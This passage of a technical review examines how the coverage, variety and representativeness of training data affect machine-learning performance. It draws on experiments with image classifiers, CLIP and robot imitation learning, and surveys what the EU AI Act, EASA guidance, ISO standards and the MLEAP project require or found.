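This is better evidence than the broader set of digits because the numbers of images are equal. However, Ahamed and colleagues tested each model on the remaining northern images, and they concede that this made the two tests different. Choosing the images that filled gaps removed all of them from the test, while random selection left most of them in.

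The reported accuracies show how much this could matter. If the two models do equally well on images without gaps, then with 879 added images, the model trained on the random selection would only have to misclassify about 14% of the gap images in its test to account for the whole difference in accuracy. With 395 added images, it would have to misclassify nearly half, so in that case the selection probably did help. It may have worked better than with the digits because Ahamed and colleagues added the gap images to a large ordinary training set, whereas Cody and colleagues continued training on small new samples.

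### Leaving out one combination at a time

A 2024 study of another satellite collection, RarePlanes, isolates the effect of a gap more cleanly. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, summarise the method:

1. Build a test set that contains every combination.
2. For each combination, build a training set that leaves it out, keeping the number of images the same.
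3. Train a new model from scratch on each training set.
4. Compare the model's results on test images with the missing combination and on the others.

Gaps involving image resolution, landscape type or hour of day affected both *precision*, the share of reported aircraft that are real, and *recall*, the share of real aircraft that the model finds. Gaps involving season affected only recall, and gaps involving the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. In their slides on the study, Lanus, Lee and Freeman report p-values of 0.0002 for landscape and precision, and 0.64 for viewing angle and precision. The p-value for season and recall is 0.038, which is weak evidence when a study tests five factors on several measures.

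A team could use this method to decide which factors belong in its coverage score. Two training sets with the same number of missing pairs are not equally risky if one lacks landscapes and the other lacks viewing angles. But the method works only for factors the team has already recorded, and it requires training a new model for every combination.

### Rare combinations

A combination can also be present in the training data but rare. Lanus, Lee and colleagues' pilot study of frequency coverage used classical learning methods on a single public dataset, so its mixed results are weak evidence about neural networks.

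Much larger evidence comes from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words occur together in the captions of 400 million training images. Common words form common pairs, so they corrected for this with *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) )

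This score is zero if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images, each showing something else alongside the object that CLIP had to name. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest scores than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.97. That must be a correlation between averages for groups of images, since each answer is either right or wrong.

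An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, making them harder to recognise, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of a second object into real photographs. With these photographs, the correlation was 0.75 and the difference in accuracy was 10 points. Further training on such edited photographs cut the difference to 1 point on new photographs edited in the same way, but had hardly any effect on the generated images. A team that fills a gap with artificial examples may therefore improve its score and its test results without solving the problem in general.

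However, a missing pair does not always lead to failure. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) examines photographs of objects that never appeared together in the training data, and reports that how often the individual objects appeared there predicts CLIP's performance. If a model has seen enough cyclists and enough snow, it may recognise a cyclist on snow without having seen the two together. A score based on pairs would still count that combination as a gap.

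*One-hot news* also found that frequency barely predicted errors, this time in models that predict how well two drugs work together on a type of cell. The number of times each drug and cell type appeared in training explained at most about 1% of the variation in squared error. The contrast with CLIP may come partly from averaging. Frequency can affect the average result for thousands of images and still be nearly useless for predicting whether the model will get a particular case wrong.

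### A trajectory planner in two cities

A test on real driving data gave a similarly weak result for individual cases. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, trained a network to predict vehicle paths in Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead, and counted how often the same set of patterns occurred in the Singapore data. Coverage rose with this count up to a chosen limit. They then combined it with an estimate of how complicated the scene was:

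competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only between −0.09 and −0.10, so the score explained about 1% of the variation. The share of paths that missed the true end point by more than two metres was higher for middle scores than for the lowest ones. Braat and colleagues point out that a planner can get an unfamiliar scene right, for example by staying still behind a stationary vehicle. They also suspect that their patterns leave out factors that affect performance.

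The study didn't report results for coverage alone, so even this weak correlation could come from complicated scenes being harder. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, but none of the nine patterns records the side of the road. A Boston scene can therefore count as fully covered even though the planner trained only on left-hand traffic.

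## Experiments that change the variety of the training data

A model may do badly on a combination missing from its training data because the combination was missing or because it is hard. Sorting errors by whether they fall in gaps in the training data, as Cody and colleagues did with rotated digits, can't fully separate these explanations. An experimenter can separate them by training models on sets that differ in variety and giving every model the same test.

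The training sets need to be the same size. Suppose a team has 1,000 images of cyclists from one town and adds 1,000 from each of nine other towns. If the detector improves, the team can't tell whether it needed more towns or just ten times as many images. Comparing 1,000 images from one town with 100 from each of ten towns would settle this. It is also a stricter test of variety, because the detector trained on ten towns has only 100 images of the first town and may do worse there. The test images should come from an eleventh town, since a test in any of the other nine would favour the detector trained on all ten.

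### New combinations of familiar things

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image network, to recognise both an object and the camera's viewing angle. One of their datasets shows five car models from five ranges of viewing angle in computer-generated street scenes, which makes 25 combinations. They held back five combinations for testing, with each car model and each angle range appearing once among the five, and trained networks on different numbers of the other 20. The training set always had 3,400 images, so ten combinations would get 340 images each and 20 would get 170.

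They did the same with 70,000 photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and with 54,000 digits in different sizes or positions. On all these datasets, accuracy on the held-back combinations rose substantially as the networks trained on more combinations, while accuracy on new images of the combinations they had trained on fell somewhat. Accuracy here is the average of the results for object and angle, which did not always rise at every step when taken separately.

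Training on more combinations could raise accuracy merely because it brings the training angles closer to the test angles. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the nearest angles and then added more distant ones, and accuracy on the held-back combinations still rose.

The share of combinations in the training set is 2-way coverage for a single pair of factors, so this experiment tests a measured score rather than just comparing hand-made training sets. But the setup favoured variety, because Madan and colleagues chose the number of images by adding more until accuracy on unseen combinations stopped improving, so further images of the same kind could no longer help. Network design also mattered. At identical coverage, two separate networks, one for objects and one for angles, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network for both, even when the separate networks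 had an eighth as many neurons.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared variety with quantity more directly. In one setting, two properties, such as colour and shape, have three values each, and the network trains on three of the nine combinations. Even with four times as many training images, accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on the ones seen. Adding combinations worked much better:

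| Share of combinations seen in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | No better than guessing |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

These figures are probably optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its results on the test data, which no team could do in practice. Gaps that a coverage score weights equally also had very different effects. When networks trained on six of nine combinations, accuracy fell by about 78% for recognising digits in new colours, but by only 3% for the orientation of an abstract shape.

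The same study also tests the image-text model CLIP. Even a collection of 400 million captioned images leaves many plausible word pairs rare or absent, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". Uselis and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal features, varying the number of combinations in the training data. The classifier did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, but it still improved when it was trained on more combinations. So a team that builds on a large pretrained model still needs variety in its own data. The experiment doesn't show how much of CLIP's robustness comes from variety in its original training data, because testing that would require retraining CLIP on datasets equal in size but different in variety.

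### Leaving out a category, or changing its share

In an experiment on emergency vehicles, leaving one kind out of the training data had a dramatic effect, but this was largely a result of the experiment's design. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, trained one detector on 504 images of six kinds of vehicle, including police vehicles, fire vehicles and tow trucks. They trained a second detector on the same number of images, with no tow trucks and more of the other five kinds. In a special test with 16 tow trucks, the first detector identified 15 and the second identified none.

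The tow-truck result doesn't show how often SMIRK's pedestrian detector, which never trained on images of children, would recognise a child. "Tow truck" is one of the classes the first detector has to output, and a detector will almost never output a class that was missing from its training data. SMIRK's detector did train on the class "pedestrian", so it can still output that class for a child.

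A second comparison, which removed fog instead of a vehicle, comes closer to that case. The full training set had only 20 foggy images, and software had added the fog to most of them. The detector trained on this set identified 10 of 15 vehicles in fog, compared with 6 for a detector trained without foggy images. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only four vehicles. Even if the detectors disagreed on only those four, all four would favor the same detector by chance one time in eight.

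Both comparisons use contrasts made by hand. Vonderhaar and colleagues also counted the contents of each set against an ontology, and the count correctly flagged the missing tow trucks and the missing fog as gaps. It gave no indication that the first gap would make the detector miss every tow truck and the second perhaps a quarter of the vehicles in fog.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, varied the proportions of men and women among the patients whose chest X-rays trained a diagnostic system. The classifiers did worse for the underrepresented sex. The experimenters also created this contrast deliberately, but it concerns proportions more than gaps. A training set with 10% women contains both sexes, so a score based only on whether each sex appears would be 100%. The result therefore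 supports counting how often each group appears, as frequency coverage does. It also shows a limit of experiments with a fixed total, in which adding an X-ray of a woman means removing one of a man. A hospital that can collect more X-rays can add some of women without removing any of men.

### Robots in new places

Many robots learn by imitation. People record demonstrations of a task, and a network learns to produce the same movements. Each recording takes time, so researchers want to know whether to record more demonstrations in the same room or in a different one.

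Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, they varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations separately. They tested the robots only in new environments or with new objects. A tester scored each step, and the highest possible overall score was 1.

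More objects and more environments both raised the scores, and more environments helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. With eight training objects, the score on new objects passed 0.8, and with 32 it passed 0.9. New environments were harder than new objects. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, each with its own object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or 50 per environment. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made hardly any difference with 16.

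Lin and colleagues counted environments but did not measure how much the environments differed. Thirty-two similar offices would count the same as 32 very different places, though a robot would presumably learn less from the offices.

Several later experiments had similar results. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes work from 2025 that used data from 3 to 104 locations and kept the number of samples fixed. Performance in new homes generally improved with more locations, and with 104 it came close to that of a model trained in the test environments. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that, with the total amount of data fixed, more scenes consistently lowered prediction errors for folding clothes and for placing a cup on a saucer. This is weaker evidence because the errors come from comparing predicted with recorded movements, without robot trials. Lin and colleagues found that a similar error measure often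 didn't match how well a robot performed.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) looks at a narrower kind of variety, in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. A robot that has only seen the cup on the left can learn to reach left whenever it hears "cup". In simulation, using four times as many of the original demonstrations did not make up for the missing alternatives, and success on altered tests was still at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar ones.

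A team with a fixed budget also has to decide which kind of variety to buy. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, drew three training sets of equal size from a collection of more than a million recordings, all made with one type of robot. After this first stage, every model had the same further training on four test tasks:

| First-stage training data | Average score |
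|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| All recordings from a tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| All recordings from the tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The set of relevant tasks did worse than the broad set, although 71% of its recordings showed skills needed in the tests, compared with 59% for the broad set. With new objects and surroundings, the broad set's advantage was 0.13 over the set with few scenes and 0.08 over the set with few tasks, so a lack of scenes did more harm than a lack of tasks. These are again hand-made contrasts, but they suggest that a team should be careful about narrowing its data to what seems relevant, at least in an early stage of training.

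### Variety that brought no gain

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports nearly the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. A robot arm learned entirely in simulation to pick up objects. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, adding more simulated environments had little effect. Increasing the number of object classes from 10 to 100 helped in simulation, but on the real robot the benefit soon levelled off. Adding demonstrations while keeping the environments and objects constant did help.

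There are several possible reasons. The robot's network had already learned from a large collection of images, which may have prepared it for unfamiliar surroundings. Each simulated environment also has several rooms, so even the smallest set may have contained plenty of variety, and the paper suggests testing with fewer environments. Each model had only 30 attempts on the real robot, all in one room. With so few attempts, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Picking up an object may also depend less on the surroundings than pouring water does.

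Some variety does harm. People perform the same movement at different speeds, so a robot that learns from many demonstrators gets conflicting examples of how far to move next when the view is the same. Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds but kept the differences in the paths people chose. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from using 2.5 times as much first-stage data. The original data would probably have rated higher on a measure of how much recordings differ, because such a measure counts inconsistencies as well as useful alternatives.

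The fall in accuracy that Madan and colleagues found on familiar combinations is a milder drawback of the same kind. It could still matter for a safety case, since familiar situations usually make up most of a system's use. A detector whose accuracy improves from 60% to 80% on situations that make up 2% of its use, but drops from 99% to 98% on the rest, makes more errors overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the rare situations are.

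### Which scores predicted performance

Apart from the share of combinations, the image and robot experiments used plain counts of categories, rooms or objects. Yang and colleagues, who developed NovelSum, are the exception in calculating a range of variety scores and comparing them with the results of training. All their sets had 10,000 examples for teaching a language model to follow instructions, and they removed anomalous texts to keep quality similar. These are the correlations with performance on two chat benchmarks for some of the 12 scores:

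| Score | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Evenness of the texts over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Spread of the texts around cluster centres | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| How closely the set represents the whole pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

The score for how closely a set represents the whole pool comes closest of these to measuring completeness. It tracked performance reasonably well with LLaMA but had almost no relation to it with the other model, so a team that had tested the score only on LLaMA would have trusted it too much.

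The correlations also depend on including sets that differ greatly from one another. Some contained only 100 different texts, copied to make 10,000, and others came from separate sources, including one written by a company's employees. Nearly any sensible score will separate a set of copies from a varied one. Teams more often have to choose between several reasonable ways of selecting from the same pool. Yang and colleagues give average results for five of these, including random selection. Across those five averages, the correlation for NovelSum is about 0.8 with both models, while for the Vendi score it is about −0.1 with LLaMA and 0.6 with Qwen. The Vendi score's overall correlation of 0.78 therefore seems to depend heavily on the extreme sets, though five points are too few for a firm conclusion.

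One selection method skips any text that is too similar to those already chosen. It gave a higher Vendi score than random selection with both models. The Qwen model trained on its selection did better than the one trained on random texts, but the LLaMA model did worse despite the higher score.

Yang and colleagues also used NovelSum to choose the training data, which is a better test than correlating scores afterwards. They repeatedly added the text that contributed most to the NovelSum score until they had 10,000 texts. LLaMA trained on this selection scored 6.47 out of 10 on one benchmark, compared with 6.18 for random selection, and 78.1 on the other, compared with 75.5. NovelSum also beat the four other selection methods. The gain over random selection is modest, and the benchmarks measure only general conversation.

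### How much variety is enough

Two of these studies come close to giving a threshold. In the experiments by Uselis and colleagues, accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most datasets once the network was trained on more than 75% of the combinations. Lin and colleagues recommend 32 environments with one object each and 50 demonstrations per environment. They tested this approach on two other tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new environments. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon.

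Neither number is a property of the data alone. Uselis and colleagues explain why with a mathematical result about networks whose internal response to an image is a sum of separate parts, such as one for colour and one for shape. In such a network, the response to an orange square follows from three other responses:

orange square = orange circle + blue square − blue circle

They prove that, under some further conditions, two combinations per value are then enough for perfect results on all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. But the networks they trained from scratch developed a strong structure of this kind only after seeing more than about 75% of the combinations. Counting the data therefore cannot establish whether a dataset is sufficient, since 20% coverage could be ample for one network and far too little for another.

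The robot recipe depends on the network in the same way. Lin and colleagues trained several versions on identical data from 32 environments for the water-pouring task. They changed only the part of the network that processes the camera image:

| Image-processing part | Score |
|---|---|
| Small, pretrained on other images | 0.66 |
| Medium, pretrained | 0.81 |
| Large, pretrained | 0.90 |
| Large, not pretrained | 0.03 |

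"Enough" also depends on the error rate a team can accept. Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law:

1 − score = *β* × *X*^*α*

*X* is the number of environments, each with its own object, and *α* is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as *X* grows but never reaches zero. For placing the mouse, they predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, about 37 times as many as they had. They fitted the curve to six points and have not tested the prediction.

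Adding more recordings without new kinds of variety improves scores even more slowly. Shi and colleagues kept the mix of tasks broad and increased the first-stage data from 100,000 recordings to a million, which raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.58. Their fitted curve has an exponent of −0.08, so halving the remaining shortfall would take thousands of times as much data.

None of these experiments tested models anywhere near the reliability that an emergency brake needs. A robot that fails to fold one towel in eight may be good enough for a laboratory, but a brake that failed that often would be useless.

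## What standards and laws require, and trials of ways to comply

European law and aviation guidance both require training data to be representative and complete, but neither specifies how to measure these qualities or sets a minimum score. Developers have to choose a method and persuade an assessor to accept it. In a two-year EU-funded project to find methods that would work in aviation, researchers concluded that every method they tested still needed expert judgement.

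### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in many regulated products. Training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in their data and work out how to address them. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" or a procedure for checking completeness.

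Terms such as "representative" are awkward to apply to both training data and test data. Paterson and colleagues, for example, want test data to lean towards difficult cases. If children at dusk appear in 2% of the scenes a car encounters, a test set that keeps the true proportions needs about 5,000 images to include 100 of them. A test set in which they appear in 20% of the images needs only 500, but it is harder to call representative.

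Developers have not yet had to comply with the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. So there are no rulings yet on how representative a dataset must be. Developers can consult guidance such as CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that brings together research, existing standards and case studies.

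### Aviation guidance and a delayed standard

For aircraft, the Act's requirements will come mainly through rules from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The agency set out its approach in a concept paper (second issue, March 2024). The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) final report* (2024), from a research project for EASA, quotes the concept paper's list of data requirements, which includes "the completeness and representativeness of the data sets".

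Developers are supposed to check both qualities against the operational design domain. EASA uses this term more narrowly than carmakers do. It calls the conditions for the whole system the *operational domain*, and reserves "operational design domain" for the conditions for the learned part, which must be described in finer detail. For a network that helps drones avoid collisions, this would include the range and distribution of every distance and speed that the network receives. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets only the objectives and does not specify tools or methods for meeting them.

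Three months before their paper came out, EASA proposed formal rules intended to turn the AI Act's requirements into detailed specifications for aviation. The agency published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and gave the industry three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* adds that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

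The proposed requirements do not depend on the type of technology, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. They are therefore unlikely to include neuron coverage, which can be computed only for neural networks. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA lists controls on data quality and representativeness among the evidence it expects from developers.

The industry is also writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, set up a joint committee in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but it missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard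 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and the document on use cases are due six months later, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them.

### Formulas for data quality

ISO/IEC 5259-2, an international standard published in 2024, provides formulas for measuring the quality of machine-learning data. The MLEAP Consortium, which studied a draft, describes the formula for *currentness*, the share of records recent enough for the intended use. If a team wants images less than five years old and 900 of its 1,000 images qualify, the score is 90%. Experts have to set the age limit, and the formula does not determine whether 90% is enough.

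For completeness, the existence of a formula can be misleading. An older standard, ISO/IEC 25012 (2008), defines completeness as having a value for every expected attribute. A common formula based on this idea is

*C* = 1 − (records with at least one missing value) / (all records)

This kind of ratio measures whether any cells are blank, and has little to do with whether the dataset contains every situation in the operational design domain. SMIRK's training set, which has no images of children, could score 100%. The MLEAP Consortium tried such ratios on a list of *Titanic* passengers, some of whose ages are missing. It did not apply them to its aviation datasets because those had no missing values.

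The draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2 also illustrated completeness and representativeness with single features, such as skin tone or postal code. A team that checked only single features would miss gaps in combinations of features, such as a lack of cyclists on snow at night.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) sets out a life cycle for datasets, in which developers derive safety requirements for the data and then verify that the data meet them. It leaves the choice of measures and targets to the developer.

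### Neuron coverage in guidance for testers

Official guidance on testing now includes neuron-level criteria. In 2020, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 listed six coverage measures for neural networks: neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. The final draft of a newer ISO/IEC specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), has a clause of at most two pages on "specialist test coverage measures", which it separates from the common ones.

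The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, released its *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* in April 2026. In this training guidance, Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026) describe three measures: neuron coverage with a threshold, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage. They think these can help testers find parts of a network that no test has activated and design tests for them. But they warn that high coverage does not guarantee that a network will cope with real-world variation, since it may have learned misleading patterns and activate the expected neurons for the wrong reasons. They therefore recommend other kinds of testing as well, and note that few commercial tools support the measures.

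This summary is more favourable to the criteria than the experiments justify, although it describes their limits in principle fairly. Studies that held test-set size fixed found that neuron-level coverage mostly had little or no relation to the number of errors a test set exposed.

The syllabus also changes two definitions in ways that affect the results. Ma and colleagues, who introduced boundary coverage, count each neuron's upper and lower limits separately. In the earlier three-neuron example, one input drove one neuron above its training range, so the score was 1/6. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues count neurons that cross either limit, so the score becomes 1/3. For k-multisection coverage, they divide the "possible output range" of each neuron, whereas Ma and colleagues divide the range seen in training. A ReLU neuron has no highest possible output, so a tester can't follow the newer definition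 literally.

### Statistical tests for representativeness

For the data themselves, Dussa-Zieger and colleagues advise testers to describe the conditions of real use, obtain reference data for those conditions and compare the dataset with them. They name two statistical tests for the comparison. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is for continuous quantities such as speed, and looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The chi-squared test is for categories. It computes

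χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

over all categories, and a large result means that the dataset probably does not match the reference.

The pedestrian example shows what such a test can miss. Suppose two teams each collect 250 images. One has no children at dusk, and the other has deliberately collected five times as many as real use would supply:

| Situation | Expected from real use | Team without children at dusk | Team with extra children at dusk |
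|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, daylight | 175 | 178 | 160 |
| Child, daylight | 50 | 51 | 47 |
| Adult, dusk | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| Child, dusk | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| χ² | | 5.1 | 81.7 |

With four categories, the usual limit is 7.8. The dataset with the dangerous gap passes, while the one a safety engineer would probably prefer fails by a wide margin. The syllabus also asks testers to verify "adequate coverage" of typical and unusual situations, which would reveal the gap, but it doesn't define "adequate".

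None of these texts sets a pass mark:

| Text | Date | Measures named | Required score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | 2024 | None | None |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | March 2024 | None prescribed | None |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | 2024 | Formulas for data quality | Left to the user |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | 2020 | Six measures of network coverage | None |
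| AI testing syllabus | April 2026 | Three measures of network coverage, two statistical tests | None |

### The MLEAP project

The MLEAP project is the most thorough public attempt to find usable methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran it from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU, according to slides from EASA. When it published the final report, EASA (2024) described their task as identifying "concrete means of compliance" with the concept paper.

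The consortium worked with data from three aviation systems:

- A collision-avoidance system for drones. Its lookup tables take up 2 gigabytes, and the aim was to replace them with a small neural network. The tables are supposed to contain every situation the system needs.
- A system that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- A system that transcribes the spoken instructions of air traffic controllers, with no more than 10% of words wrong. The recordings comprise 100 hours of English with a French accent and 50 hours with a Chinese accent.

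It first identified 17 factors that determine how much data a system needs or can make a dataset less complete or representative. Seven are technical requirements, such as task difficulty, model design, intended autonomy and expected robustness. Six are steps in preparing data, including sampling, labelling and creating artificial examples. The other four are competing qualities: balance, relevance, diversity and currentness.

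Many of these factors conflict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records have no age, and a team fills each blank with the average. The records are then complete in the sense of ISO/IEC 25012, but 100 people have an age that may be wrong, and the dataset contains far too many people of average age. Similarly, adding examples of rare conditions to improve robustness makes the data less representative.

The consortium then reviewed more than 80 references, shortlisted 19 methods, tools and frameworks, and prepared trials of eight approaches. One was neuron coverage, which the team kept as a "complementary observation tool" but did not expect to be strong enough on its own. The team dropped the more detailed criteria from *DeepGauge* because it considered one method of this kind sufficient.

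The reasoning behind this choice is weak. The team expected a well-trained network to activate its neurons evenly and consistently across inputs, so an input with an unusual pattern would be a possible corner case. But Pei and colleagues found that ordinary images of different digits activate partly different neurons, so an unusual pattern may just mean that the image shows a different digit.

### Results on the collision-avoidance tables

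The tables should have been the easiest case. The consortium examined them with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which replaces many features with a few new axes. The first axis captures as much of the data's variation as possible, and each later axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A person can plot the data on two of these axes and look for empty areas. The team expected an even cloud of points, which would confirm that it was using the method correctly.

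Instead, the plot had an even area on one side and vertical lines with clear gaps between them on the other. To rule out a mistake, the team ran the same analysis on 13,910 measurements from gas sensors, and that plot looked normal. The team later noticed, while preparing a different method, that most features in the tables take only a few values: 12 for the speed of each aircraft, 39 for the distance between the aircraft and 41 for each of two angles. This probably explains the gaps, but the results still made it less certain that the tables were complete, and the consortium classed them as inconclusive.

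Another oddity was that the first axis captured practically all of the variation. This can happen when features have very different units. A distance in thousands of feet varies by much larger numbers than an angle in radians, so without rescaling, the first axis may show little except distance. The team had not yet checked for this when it wrote up the trial.

The trial is useful for thinking about completeness, because a table can contain every combination of its listed values and still have no entry for a distance between two of them. A network trained on the table will still produce an answer for that distance. Whether the missing entry counts as a gap depends on how much the correct instruction can change between neighbouring entries, and a plot of the inputs cannot show that.

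An even cloud would not have shown that the data were representative either, because some encounters are far more common than others, and a dataset that matched real use would have dense and sparse areas. The plot of the gas data was also easy to misread. The points for acetone were widely scattered, although the dataset had more measurements of acetone than of any other gas. The consortium thought it would probably be wrong to read the scatter as a lack of data, but suspected that a model might do worse on acetone.

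The consortium also tried the method by Asudeh and colleagues that reports the largest under-represented patterns. No software was available, so the team wrote its own and tested it on 891 *Titanic* passengers, described by sex, class and whether they survived. With the minimum set at 223 passengers, a quarter of the total, male survivors count as under-represented because there were only 109 of them. Few men survived the shipwreck, so adding more male survivors would make the data less accurate. The method can show where a dataset has few examples, but someone who knows the domain has to decide whether it should have more.

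The team considered this a promising tool for getting an overview of a dataset, but had trouble choosing the minimum, since each new value required another run and a comparison of the results. In the first round of trials, the team did not get to the collision-avoidance tables, whose numerical features it first had to divide into bins.

### Aircraft damage and air traffic speech

Photographs and speech don't come with columns of values to count. For images, the consortium started with about 49,000 photographs of crops and weeds from an agricultural robotics competition, as a stand-in for images of aircraft damage. Both tasks involve drawing a box around each object and naming it, and LNE already knew the competition data well.

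One of the methods was *entropy*, which measures how evenly items are spread over categories. If a dataset of 100 photographs of dents has half on wings and half on doors, its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two categories. If 90 are on wings and 10 on doors, it is 0.47 bits. But if 90% of real dents are on wings, the second split is the representative one, even though its entropy is lower. A team therefore needs to know the true proportions before it can interpret the score. It also needs labels for the subcategories, which cost money and are sometimes impossible to obtain.

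The methods the consortium tried gave some information about images, but they did not easily give a direct figure for completeness or representativeness.

Speech was harder. The plan was to convert each recording into an embedding with a large pretrained model and compare datasets by the similarity of their embeddings, but the embeddings gave no helpful results. Even if the method had worked, it could only have shown whether one dataset resembled another, for example whether the test recordings resembled the training recordings.

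The consortium could still name several shortcomings of the speech data without any score. The project that supplied the recordings had not balanced the vocabulary or evaluated the rate of speech, and it had left out some Chinese terms. Phrases also differ between airports. People who knew the project and air traffic control could identify these problems by asking what controllers say.

### Why expert judgement remained necessary

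The consortium concluded that "no tested solution isolates even a subset of the influence factors". A low score might come from poor labels, a badly chosen model or a real gap in the data, and none of the methods could distinguish these causes. Most were designed for other purposes, such as finding wrong labels or explaining a model's errors. The consortium still called the results encouraging. It rejected few methods outright and thought that several used together could help structure an expert's assessment. The methods served classification systems reasonably well, but transcription and other kinds of system much less well.

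The consortium writes that an objective estimate of completeness or representativeness requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the system will encounter. A team that already knew this would have little need for an estimate. In 2021, the French certification working group that wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* had already doubted that representativeness can always be achieved. If they were right, a rule that demands it without qualification would exclude some systems however carefully their developers worked. The AI Act avoids this by requiring data to be only "sufficiently" representative, but it leaves the assessor to decide what is sufficient.

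The consortium suggested that where no method exists for checking a property of the data, regulators could list that property as a point for attention instead of making it a formal requirement. This would be more honest than demanding a score that nobody knows how to interpret, but two assessors could reach different decisions about the same dataset.

The consortium recommends that developers derive data requirements from the operational design domain before collecting data, and study the model's errors after training. If the model misses its targets, the team can improve the data. This advice is practical, but a team following it may accept its training data because the model passed its tests, even if the test data come from the same collection and are missing the same situations as the training data.

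## Evidence from driving and other deployed systems

To test a coverage score directly, researchers would measure how completely the training data of many deployed systems covered their operational design domains, then check whether the systems with larger gaps failed more often. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, for driving or any other use. Driving-system testers also have no agreed stopping point. ISO/PAS 8800 lets developers choose their own measures, and *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, found that practitioners knew how to keep adding test scenarios but had no established way to tell when they had enough.

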